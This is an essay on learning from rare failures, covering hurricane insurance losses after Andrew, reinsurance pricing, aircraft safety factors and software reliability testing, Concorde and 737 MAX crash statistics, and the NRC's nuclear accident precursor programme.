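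As Andrew came ashore, AIR estimated that the loss could exceed $13 billion and faxed the figure to its clients. Early industry projections were around $5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026). An AIR executive told Business Insurance that the clients' reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage". By Clark's accounts, the industry took six to nine months to accept the size of the loss. The final bill was $15.5 billion, so AIR's first estimate was about 16% too low, while a maximum of $7 billion was 55% too low.

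Eleven insurers failed by the usual count, though counts differ. Lecomte and Gahagan list nine that Andrew bankrupted directly, eight of them Florida companies whose assets exceeded their debts by only $1.4 million to $4.4 million each. The nine left more than $400 million in unpaid claims. The levy that paid for Florida's fund for customers of failed insurers could raise only about $70 million, so the state doubled the levy and let the fund borrow. The levies bankrupted a tenth insurer.

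Much of the information was therefore available before Andrew, and the loss mainly compelled insurers to act on it. Andrew did add some evidence. It was the model's first major public test and gave people good reason to trust it more. Investigators also learned that builders had ignored the building code and that shortages of materials and workers had made repairs more expensive. But insurers didn't need any of this to see that a storm like Hugo would cost far more in Miami.

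Most of this story comes from Clark and other modellers, who gained a lot of business from Andrew. But her 1986 paper shows that the method and the warning came before the hurricane, and an executive at Swiss Re, a reinsurer that did not sell AIR's model, told Business Insurance that the industry "was caught napping".

### What insurers and Florida changed

Reinsurers soon demanded to know how much property each insurer covered in each county. They later asked for figures by zip code, and from the 2000s American insurers could give the location of individual buildings (Johnson, 2017, *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*). Catastrophe models became standard tools, and modellers had new claims data for adjusting their damage functions.

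Many insurers also tried to leave Florida. By early 1993, 39 planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies there. Lecomte and Gahagan list new model results among the reasons, but also insurers' recent losses and the high price of reinsurance. Florida restricted the cancellations and created an insurer of last resort, which had 937,000 household policies by September 1996. Its early prices undercut private insurers, so the state took on risk at premiums that were probably too low. It raised homeowners' premiums by 90% between 1993 and 1998.

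After the storm, investors brought in new capital by setting up reinsurers in Bermuda. Florida also created a catastrophe fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses. At the end of 1997 the fund could pay about $8 billion, but $6 billion of that was money it expected to borrow after a storm and repay through levies on insurers. Insurers also moved some of the risk to homeowners by setting hurricane deductibles as a percentage of a home's insured value. With a 2% deductible on a house insured for $200,000, the owner pays the first $4,000 of damage.

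Building codes were a more direct remedy because they reduce the damage. Before Andrew, standards and enforcement varied widely between counties, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *25 Years Later, Hurricane Andrew's Lessons Still Resonate*. Florida eventually adopted a statewide code, and a new grading system scored how well local authorities enforced building codes.

### Scarce capital or better beliefs

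Reinsurance prices rose steeply after Andrew. This could be failure feedback, with reinsurers charging more because they had learned that hurricanes were more dangerous than they had thought. But prices could also rise because a huge loss uses up reinsurers' capital, and new capital is expensive to raise quickly. With less capital to put at risk, reinsurers sell less cover and charge more for it, even if their beliefs about hurricanes haven't changed.

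Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, tried to separate the two explanations. They studied 489 contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter arranged for 37 insurers between 1970 and 1994. They simulated 1,250 years of catastrophes to estimate each contract's expected payout, and defined the price as the premium divided by that payout. At a price of 2, the reinsurer charged twice the expected payout, so half the premium was loading.

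By this measure, reinsurers in the 1970s and early 1980s sometimes charged less than the expected loss, so the loading was negative. In 1993 the price was five to seven times its historical average.

A rise in the price of reinsurance with a fall in the amount suggests a shortage of capital but doesn't prove it, because Froot and O'Connell used a fixed estimate of the risk. If everyone decided that hurricanes were twice as likely as before, a fair premium would double, but their data would show a doubled price for the same risk.

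So they compared contracts that faced different hazards. A hurricane might change people's beliefs about hurricanes, but it should have little effect on their beliefs about earthquakes. Changed beliefs should therefore raise prices mainly on contracts exposed to hurricanes, while scarce capital should raise prices on all contracts, because the same money backs all of them.

After Andrew, reinsurance prices rose on all contracts, and they rose the most on those least exposed to hurricanes. Froot and O'Connell estimated that a $10 billion catastrophe raised the average price of reinsurance by 19% to 40% over the next year and cut the amount insurers bought by 5% to 16%. In the estimate with the 19% rise, even an insurer with the whole market in the affected region would have paid only about 4% more than one with no business there.

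In a comment published with the paper, the economist Jeremy Stein points out that Froot and O'Connell had to estimate each contract's exposure from market shares and simulations. Errors in those estimates would make the link between exposure and price look weaker than it was, and the general rise in prices look more important. Stein doubts that such errors could account for the result, and considers the comparison after Andrew perhaps the most convincing evidence in the paper.

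Another problem with assuming that insurers learn little about earthquakes from a hurricane is that Andrew gave them reason to think their whole method of estimating catastrophes was bad. An insurer that had used a rough percentage of insured value for hurricanes might have used one for earthquakes too, and a sensible reinsurer would have raised prices for both. But this doesn't explain why prices rose most for the least exposed contracts. It also fits poorly with the fall in prices after 1994, when insurers still remembered Andrew but new capital had arrived.

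Scarce capital therefore seems to explain most of the jump in prices. Changed beliefs are a much more convincing explanation for the adoption of models and better data than for the price rise. The price rise was also a strange safety margin. Reinsurers earned more for each dollar of risk, but insurers bought less protection, so they kept more of the risk just after a catastrophe had weakened them.

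### Falling prices in 2025 and 2026

Reinsurance has become much cheaper again. The broker Howden's index fell 8% in January 2025, the first January price fall for catastrophe reinsurance since 2017 (Dyson, 2025). It fell another 14.7% in January 2026, the largest drop since 2014 (Howden, 2026), for a combined drop of about 22%. A survey suggests that prices will most likely fall a further 7.5% to 15% in 2027 (Evans, 2026), which would leave them 27% to 33% below their 2024 level.

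When a premium falls and the expected loss doesn't, the loading falls by a larger percentage than the premium. Suppose a contract has an expected loss of $5 million and a premium of $10 million, which makes the loading $5 million. A 14.7% cut lowers the premium to $8.53 million and the loading to $3.53 million, so the loading falls by 29%.

These cuts are also far larger than the correction rule for rare failures would allow. If reinsurers raised prices by 30% after a 1-in-100-year loss and wanted the rises and cuts to balance, they should lower prices by only about 0.3% in each year without one. Reinsurers don't set prices by this rule, and they now have models that can show them the risk even in quiet years, but the models don't prevent competition. Verisk's *2026 global modeled catastrophe losses report* (2026) warns that a year without a hurricane landfall can "lull the market into thinner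 pricing", although one such year is very weak evidence compared with 100,000 simulated years.

But 2025 was quiet only for American hurricanes. Wildfires in Los Angeles caused the largest insured wildfire loss ever, and insured catastrophe losses worldwide exceeded $100 billion for the sixth straight year. Reinsurers' capital still grew by 8%, to about $501 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Capital inflows drive rate pullback at January 2026 renewals*. Prices fell after a year of heavy losses because the losses hadn't made capital scarce, as Froot and O'Connell's explanation would predict.

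The extra capital is itself a safety margin, so cheaper reinsurance doesn't necessarily make insurers less safe. In *Viewpoint*, an analysis from the rating agency S&P, Bender (2026) reports that reinsurers' capital is at a record high relative to their risks. Bender expects profits to shrink through 2027 but still cover the cost of capital if catastrophe losses stay within reinsurers' annual budgets. The larger danger is that low prices will encourage reinsurers to take on more risk, or investors to withdraw their money, before the next very large loss.

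### Bigger storms and too much trust in models

Three months after Andrew, Clark wrote that it was not the "Big One" and that people were wrong to treat it as a freak storm. She thought a severe hurricane in Long Island and New England could cost insurers more than $20 billion. Andrew also missed central Miami by about 20 miles. According to modellers' estimates in Insurance Journal, a storm on Andrew's path would cost insurers roughly $70 billion to $100 billion today, and a direct hit on Miami could cost more than $200 billion. An insurer that raised its maximum from $7 billion to Andrew's $15.5 billion would still have underestimated how much a hurricane could cost.

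Models can help insurers avoid that mistake, but Clark thinks they have created a new kind of complacency. In her 2016 article, she writes that the industry had become "far too comfortable" with the maximum losses that models produce. In Texas, for example, the usual models put the 1-in-100-year loss at about $40 billion, which means that total losses have a 1% chance of exceeding that amount in a year. But a hurricane of 1-in-100-year strength that hit near Houston or Galveston could cost over $150 billion. An insurer with 1% of the market that had prepared for its share of $40 billion would have $400 million and might owe $1.5 billion.

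Clark's new company sells a tool for examining such storms, so she has a financial interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is correct. She also objects to using models to price single policies, where she estimates the uncertainty at several hundred percent.

The record since 1992 gives insurers some reason for confidence. A senior AIR modeller told Insurance & Technology that insurers had come through Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Japanese earthquake of 2011 "battered but unbroken", and credited the models. *The 30th anniversary of hurricane Andrew* (2022), a review of coastal insurance markets, finds little volatility over those 30 years in most states except Florida. It attributes Florida's volatility most likely to population growth, and to fraudulent claims and expensive lawsuits, which better hurricane simulations would not have predicted.

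## Aircraft, with a safety factor taken from safe flight and reliability learned from crashes

Unlike hurricane insurers, who raised their estimates only after a disaster, American aircraft engineers lowered their main safety factor after years of safe flight. In the early 1930s the US Army Air Corps reduced its nominal factor from 2 to 1.5, largely because pilots were already using more of their aircraft's strength than a factor of 2 implied and bringing the aircraft back undamaged. The factor is still 1.5. This counts against the idea that losses set margins, but only for structural strength. Crashes have had much more influence on the reliability of airliners as a whole.

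### How 2 became 1.5

Wilbur Wright told his father in 1900 that his flying machine would hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s American designers were using load factors. At a load factor of 6, the wings carry six times the aircraft's weight. The rules set the load factor that the structure had to survive, which engineers commonly assumed was about twice the largest a pilot would probably impose. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of Air Force practice, describes this assumption as largely an opinion, based on limited flight data.

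Flight tests soon contradicted it. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a PW-1 fighter designed for a load factor of 8.5 and reached 7.8, so the margin on that flight was about 9%, not 100%. The Army then raised the requirement for fighters to 12. In 1930 a pilot reached 9 in a PW-9 fighter built to the higher standard, which left a margin of about 33%. The Army learned this without a crash because instruments recorded how close each flight came to the limit.

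The 1930 tests also measured the loads on the tail, which reached about two-thirds of the design value. Suppose the tail could hold 150 units and the largest measured load was 100. A safety factor of 2 would require strengthening the tail to hold 200, and one report did recommend higher design loads. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5, which the tail already met. Muller and Schmid point out that the data could not establish which factor was right.

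The Air Corps adopted the lower factor, 1.5, for tails in 1930 and for aircraft in general in 1934. Epstein, an Air Corps engineer, later recalled that aircraft were flying at two-thirds of their ultimate load or more and nothing was happening to them, so a lower factor seemed natural. Zipay and colleagues write that the number, like the rules of baseball, has no single origin.

The lower safety factor didn't necessarily make aircraft weaker. Shanley, an engineer at the civil aviation regulator, favoured 1.5 because it let pilots use more of the strength their aircraft already had. If an aircraft can survive a load factor of 9, a safety factor of 2 limits its pilots to 4.5, while 1.5 lets them go to 6. The Air Corps combined the new safety factor with explicit limits on speed and load. It chose not to cover the highest recorded loads, because fighters designed for the necessary load factor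 of 15.75 would have been too heavy to perform well.

Failures therefore had little to do with the choice of 1.5. Engineers measured loads, looked for damage and considered weight. An undamaged aircraft shows only that its structure can carry the loads it has already met. It gives very little evidence of how often a storm will produce loads more than 1.5 times the expected maximum. The factor worked well enough for the Air Corps to keep it, but nobody seems to have calibrated it to a target for that rate.

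### What the factor covers

According to Zipay and colleagues, the safety factor covers loads above the design limit, dangerous bending under those loads, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis, bad design, or manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes. They consider it luck if the spare strength saves an aircraft with missing parts.

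Engineers haven't always agreed on what the factor covers. In 1939 the head of the Air Corps' structures branch considered lowering it because better aluminium alloys were becoming available. He left it alone after hearing that it was tied to many uncertainties, including metal fatigue and inaccurate stress analysis, and might help an aircraft survive shell fire. Zipay and colleagues now exclude inaccurate analysis. But the extra metal strengthens the aircraft whatever the engineer's reason for adding it, just as the spare strength in Roebling's cables covered a fraud he had not foreseen.

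In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and dived 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The people on board felt forces of up to five times their weight, but the captain regained control and the aircraft held together. In March 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan after flying into severe turbulence, with gusts that far exceeded its design limit.

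Zipay and colleagues list seven airliners that broke up in flight between 1963 and 1991, and the required safety factor stayed at 1.5 throughout. More strength was not the obvious remedy for some of them, including a Boeing 767 whose thrust reverser, a device for slowing down after landing, deployed in mid-air.

They also use a simple model to estimate the effect of changing the factor. It assumes that loads follow a bell curve and that every aircraft breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If the design limit is three standard deviations out, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5 standard deviations, which about 3.4 loads in a million exceed. A factor of 1.4 raises that to 13 in a million, while a factor of 2 lowers it to 1 in a billion. Going from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4% of the structure's weight and make a break-up roughly four times as likely.

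These numbers depend on the far end of the bell curve, where engineers have the fewest measurements. Thunderstorms may well produce extreme gusts more often than a bell curve predicts.

### Why tests cannot show one failure in a billion hours

An airliner also needs engines, controls and software that almost never fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires each safety-critical system to average more than a billion hours between failures. In *The Aviation Paradox*, John Downer (2017) asks how anyone could know this about a new aircraft, since a single test system would have to run without failure for over 114,000 years.

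Even that would be fairly weak evidence. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Anything higher would make the clean record too surprising. So

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

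p ≈ 3/n.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. To show that an aircraft system fails less than once per billion hours, engineers would have to run it for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. A system that fails once per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of running for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

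Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make the test practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running together, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies.

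Fixing faults during the tests does not solve the problem either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of what it had been, so the next fault took about four times as long to appear. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. As a system gets safer, people learn from its failures more slowly because it fails less often.

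The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand flights in calm weather are weak evidence of safety in storms. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes independence with one who has some doubt about it. As the software passes more tests, the first assessor's confidence climbs towards certainty. The lowest confidence the second could reasonably hold rises for a while and then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes can also be a sign that the tests keep missing the fault.

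*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds an exception for software so simple that it might contain no faults. For such software, more successful tests can't reduce the assessor's confidence, but doubts about whether the tests are independent keep that confidence below certainty.

Regulators try to get round the limits of testing with redundancy. If an aircraft has two independent systems and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Engineers can test each system to the standard of one failure in 100,000 hours and multiply the probabilities. But suppose 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems at once. The chance of losing both is about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher. To use the figure of 1 in 10 billion, engineers have to know that such shared causes are extremely rare,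 which is as hard to test as the original claim.

The tests also require judgement. The FAA has engineers fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into a running engine, and experts still disagree about the right type, number and speed of the birds. Downer argues that tests and models with this many uncertain assumptions should not be able to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, although airliners do appear to be about that reliable.

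### Learning from crashes and changing designs slowly

Downer argues that the FAA really relies on the record of earlier airliners, although its paperwork suggests that it relies on tests and models. Regulators look at how earlier airliners performed, check that the design changes are unlikely to reduce reliability, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. This works because manufacturers change airliners very slowly. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, even though both promised to save weight and fuel.

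That explains how regulators can predict reliability, but manufacturers still had to achieve it. Downer thinks they did this by investigating failures and correcting one detail after another. His example is the Comet, the first jet airliner. After two Comets broke up in the early 1950s, investigators found that stress had cracked the metal at the corners of the rectangular windows. The manufacturer's pressure tests had not reproduced real flight closely enough to reveal the problem. Airliners now have windows with rounded corners.

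This failure feedback changed the shape of a window rather than a general safety factor. Downer argues that such specific lessons accumulate when designs change slowly, whereas a manufacturer with a radically different design has to start almost from the beginning. He thinks nuclear reactors are too few and too varied for their regulators to copy the method.

Downer says that service records have since confirmed most of the FAA's predictions, but that can't be literally true of each system. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's commercial jets have flown about 1.97 billion hours since 1959. Even if every jet had carried the same part and it had never failed, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as 1.5 failures per billion hours.

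Checking many systems together is much easier. If an airliner has 100 critical systems and each barely meets the standard, one of them should fail every 10 million hours. Boeing's figures imply that the 737-600 to -900 models have made about 137 million flights, or roughly 270 million hours at the average length of a jet flight. At that rate, they should have had about 27 such failures. They have had 11 fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft, from all causes. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but the record fits Downer's claim for the aircraft as a whole.

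*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers a different explanation for software. Certification standards impose many checks on how programmers write and verify it, including 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software. Passing those checks might justify, say, 90% confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. Software without such faults never fails dangerously, so the same confidence applies however many flights the software makes.

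Early flights can then reduce the remaining 10% chance that the program is faulty. If a faulty program would fail once in 1,000 flights, 3,000 safe flights reduce that chance to about 0.6%. But if it would fail once in a million flights, the chance stays at almost 10%. Early experience therefore quickly removes the faults that cause failures most often, but the rarest remain until the fleet is large. Littlewood and Strigini presented this as a theory that still needed experiments. It is compatible with Downer's account, because people presumably learned which checks to require partly from earlier failures.

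### Concorde's single crash

Downer uses Concorde as an example of a manufacturer giving up slow change. The supersonic airliner had a new type of wing and special heat-resistant alloys, and it cruised higher than any earlier airliner. Fourteen Concordes entered service and made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. Downer says the Boeing 737 made about 232 million over the same period. One Concorde crashed, on take-off from Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

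One crash in 50,000 flights is a rate of 2 in 100,000, or 20 per million. But a single crash is compatible with a very wide range of true rates. At the bottom of the usual 95% interval, the chance of seeing one or more crashes is only 2.5%. If m is the expected number of crashes, this means

1 − e⁻ᵐ = 0.025, so m ≈ 0.025.

At the top, the chance of seeing one crash or none is only 2.5%:

e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.6.

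Dividing both by 50,000 gives an interval from about 5 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, with the upper end about 220 times the lower.

The table compares Concorde with Boeing's figures for accidents that killed someone and destroyed the aircraft. The last column gives the chance of at least one such accident in 50,000 flights at each accident rate.

| Aircraft | Fatal losses | Per million flights | Chance of one or more in 50,000 flights |
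|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | 1 | 20 | 63% |
| 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 | 4.3% |
| 737-300 to -500 | 21 | 0.27 | 1.3% |
| 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| All jets | 520 | 0.52 | 2.6% |

The fairest comparison is with the 737-100 and -200, because they were designed at about the same time as Concorde. If Concorde had been as safe as they were, it would have had a 4.3% chance of at least one crash. That makes Downer's conclusion likely, but far from certain. The lower end of Concorde's interval, about 0.5 per million, is below the rate for the early 737s.

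Downer's figure of 232 million flights is probably too high. Dividing Boeing's accident counts by its rates gives about 280 million flights for all 737s up to the end of 2025. The two older families account for only about 136 million of those, and the 737-600 to -900 models did not enter service until the late 1990s. A lower figure would hardly change the comparison, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from Concorde's one crash.

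Before that crash, Concorde had never had a fatal accident. By the rule of three, about 50,000 flights without one are still consistent with a rate of up to 60 fatal crashes per million flights, roughly 70 times that of the early 737s. There was therefore very little evidence for Concorde's safety in June 2000, and still too little a month later, after the crash, to know its true rate.

The crash rate also can't establish that Concorde's unusual design was to blame for the crash, because airlines also used and maintained Concorde differently from other airliners. Separating these explanations would require more crashes or a detailed analysis of this one.

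### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case for Downer. It was a new version of an airliner that had been in service for about half a century, so Boeing appeared to have changed the design slowly. On 29 October 2018, a MAX less than three months old crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another, less than four months old, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 (Daniels 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

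In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The long record of earlier 737s was good evidence about the parts Boeing had kept, but it provided no evidence about the new software.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes formal methods for a similar problem in self-driving cars. Some let an assessor count safe operation before a software change as evidence of safety after it, but only by assuming that the change was an improvement. Others start with a small deployment and expand it as safe experience accumulates. For the MAX, the first approach would have failed because that assumption was false. Starting with a small fleet might have exposed fewer people, but the fault would also have taken longer to appear.

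In a later article, *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer argues that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications", but can never define a light modification perfectly. They depend on the manufacturer's judgement, and he thinks Boeing's judgement has declined as managers with business degrees gained influence over engineers. He attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, unlike the Comet crashes, which exposed something engineers had no good way to know.

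This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because a slowly changing design that proves safe counts as a success for the method, while a crash can be blamed on the manufacturer losing the culture that made the method work. A fair test would require someone to judge a manufacturer's culture before any of its aircraft crash.

The MAX also shows how slow correction can be. The Jakarta crash should have been enough to reveal the danger, but airlines kept flying the aircraft for another 132 days, and regulators grounded it worldwide only after the second crash. Even if the MAX had made a million flights by then, an aircraft as safe as the previous 737 family would have had only a 0.3% chance of two or more fatal losses.

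By the end of 2025 the MAX's crash rate had fallen to 0.27 per million flights. That is still more than three times the rate of the family before it, but with only two crashes the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 1 per million. We can't tell from the statistics alone whether the MAX is now less safe than its predecessor. The better reason for confidence in it is that engineers found the cause of the crashes and changed the software.

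A much larger innovation, fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands through computers, appears to have gone well. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for airliners with these controls, compared with 0.14 for the previous generation. Accidents in which the crew loses control are 91% less common, probably in part because the computers can stop a pilot from taking the aircraft outside safe limits.

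Airbus makes most of these aircraft, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Older aircraft may also fly for poorer airlines or on more dangerous routes. But a threefold difference within the same ten years is hard to reconcile with the idea that change is usually dangerous. Downer can fairly reply that the military had already used this technology for decades. His argument is strongest as a warning against untested change, and manufacturers can reduce this danger by testing new technology elsewhere first.

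### Fewer crashes to learn from

The fatal accident rate for the world's commercial jets was 60% lower between 2016 and 2025 than in the decade before, even though airlines had few crashes to learn from. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in that period, or about three a year. If airlines learned mainly from crashes, we would expect safety to improve more slowly as crashes became rarer.

One explanation is that airlines have learned to use smaller events, including near misses, which could have become serious losses but did not. The United States has run a confidential system for reporting near misses since 1976. Training crews to communicate better and question each other's decisions became standard in the 1980s. In the 1990s, airlines also began to adopt formal systems for finding risks before they cause an accident.

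The timing only partly supports this explanation. In Boeing's record, fatal accidents fell most sharply in the first decade of jet travel, before any of these programmes began. Early jets crashed often, so engineers had plenty of failures to learn from and many serious faults to correct. Near-miss reporting can't explain that early fall, but it could help explain why the rate kept falling after crashes had become rare.

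Fatal accidents have also become a smaller share of all accidents. Boeing counts about 2.4 non-fatal accidents for every fatal one from 1959 to 2025, but nearly 9 for every fatal one from 2016 to 2025. Investigators therefore have far more non-fatal accidents to study for each fatal one, and probably many more near misses, which these figures leave out. But the ratio may have risen simply because stronger seats, better evacuation and safer aircraft made more accidents survivable.

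New aircraft, better training and stricter regulation all arrived during the same decades, so we can't tell from the worldwide trend what effect reporting had. Comparing airlines that flew similar aircraft but began serious near-miss reporting at different times would be more informative.

Even the count of crashes depends on what investigators know. Airbus and Boeing both leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Leaving it out is reasonable for a statistical report, but it makes the latest figures look slightly better than they should. Airbus counts only three fatal accidents in 2025, so adding one would raise the year's rate by a third.

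In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to the hole were empty. The panel appeared to be missing crucial bolts, and inspectors reportedly found badly bolted panels on other aircraft. Downer expects Boeing to fix the bolts, but he is more worried about the decisions that allowed such a simple mistake, because similar decisions may take decades to affect the accident record.

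## Nuclear reactors, where near misses are counted because accidents are few

Aircraft engineers learned from hundreds of crashes, but reactor engineers have had very few accidents to learn from. In 2011 the world had about 400 working power reactors. Downer points out that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their record would still be about ten times too short to show that reactors are as reliable as regulators require. For example, under the rule of three, it takes 300,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without an accident to show a rate below one accident in 100,000 reactor-years. Four hundred reactors running from 1956 to 2011 would have supplied 22,000.

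Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Some cool the core with pressurised water, others with boiling water or gas, and most types have gone through several generations. Builders adapt each plant to the local risk of earthquakes and floods. After the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, nuclear experts repeatedly said that the designs of those reactors had little bearing on the safety of plants elsewhere.

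The experts had a point, especially about Chernobyl, whose reactor had no containment building like those around American reactors. But the argument also weakens the evidence for safety, because if a meltdown in one design is poor evidence about another, so is a year without a meltdown.

Downer concludes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unlike its aviation counterpart, has to predict reliability from tests and models. He expects reactors to be less reliable than their assessments predict. Some lessons carry over between plants. For example, he doubts that anyone will again put all of a reactor's backup generators underground. But because every plant is different, reactors yield fewer detailed lessons of the kind that made airliners safe, and those lessons are less useful.

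### Three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years

The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By early 1983, the average of the published assessments was about 3 in 10,000, six times as high, according to a memo from the NRC's head of research (Minogue 1983, *Interim Research Information Letter 136*).

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, caused severe core damage. That is 1.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 4.4. At the 1975 rate, we would expect one accident by now, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. At the 1983 average, we would expect six, and the chance of three or fewer is about 15%. The record therefore can't clearly rule out either figure, although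 one is six times the other.

The estimated rate also depends on which events are counted. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents raises the rate to 2.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, though one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Including early partial meltdowns, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, would raise it further. An American engineer who excluded foreign accidents as irrelevant would have one accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with an interval from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. The ratio between those bounds is the same as for Concorde.

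### How the NRC scores a near miss

Because accidents are rare, the NRC also studies near misses. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how likely each serious near miss, called a precursor, was to end in core damage.

The idea came from critics of the 1975 study, which was the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. Such an assessment lists accident paths, gives each a probability and adds them up. In 1978 the Lewis Committee, which reviewed the study, recommended that analysts apply the same method to real events at working plants. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) reports that the committee also recognised that the study might have missed some accident paths, although it thought they would add little to the risk.

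The NRC started the programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, a history of the programme, Sattison (2004) regrets the timing. People urgently wanted to know whether another such accident was coming, so analysts concentrated on how close each event had come to core damage and paid less attention to which kinds of fault were most common.

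American nuclear plant owners must report every failure of a safety function and every departure from their licence conditions. Inspectors work permanently at each plant and the penalties are severe, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". This largely solves the problem of hidden failures, at least for faults that people recognise as faults.

A contractor then reads the reports, which have lately numbered 100 to 200 a year. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the contractor looks for shutdowns with complications, losses of outside power, failures of safety systems, and anything else that an experienced reviewer thinks could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst examines the rest, and a second analyst checks the work. If an event turns out to be a precursor, the plant's owner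 has 30 days to comment.

To score an event, the analyst uses a computer model of the plant, with branches for each safety system working or failing. The analyst sets the failure probability of whatever failed to 1, leaves the other equipment at its usual failure rates, and allows for the crew's chances of repairing things in time. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage. The total is the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the event would have ended that way given what had already gone wrong.

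Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. If the other generator fails once in 50 attempts, and the crew then fails to restore power in time once in 20, the conditional probability is

1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000.

The second generator may have started perfectly on the day, but the analyst still counts the chance that it would not.

Some faults lie hidden until a test reveals them. For these, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted:

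increase = T × f × (p₁ − p₀).

Here T is how long the fault lasted, f is how often events that require the broken equipment occur, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances that such an event leads to core damage if the equipment is broken and if it is working, respectively. Suppose a pump is broken for three months, and an event requires it once every ten years on average. The chance that such an event leads to core damage is 1 in 1,000 without the pump and 1 in 100,000 with it. The fault then raises the chance of core damage by 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.00099, or about 1 in 40,000.

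Two overlapping faults can be much worse than either alone, so analysts search the plant's other reports, going back at most a year. But owners don't usually have to report the failure of just one of several backup units, so analysts may miss some overlaps.

An event counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000, and a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. For events such as reactor shutdowns, the lowest threshold can be higher, because analysts compare them with a plain loss of normal cooling at the same plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The event scored 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so it didn't count as a precursor.

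Analysts also have to limit the further failures they imagine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* notes that if analysts combined every fault with a ruptured reactor vessel, every fault would become a precursor.

Scores can also give an accident rate. Suppose a group of reactors runs for 100 reactor-years and has three precursors, with scores of 1/10,000, 1/20,000 and 1/500,000. Adding the scores and dividing by the years gives

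(0.0001 + 0.00005 + 0.000002) / 100 ≈ 0.0000015,

or about 1.5 accidents per million reactor-years. Without the scores, 100 reactor-years with no accident would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100, which is about 20,000 times higher. Nearly all of the extra precision comes from the model.

The worst events account for most of the total. Leaving out the smallest of the three lowers the estimate by about 1%, while adding one event with a score of 1/1,000 would make it almost eight times as high.

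### Early and recent results

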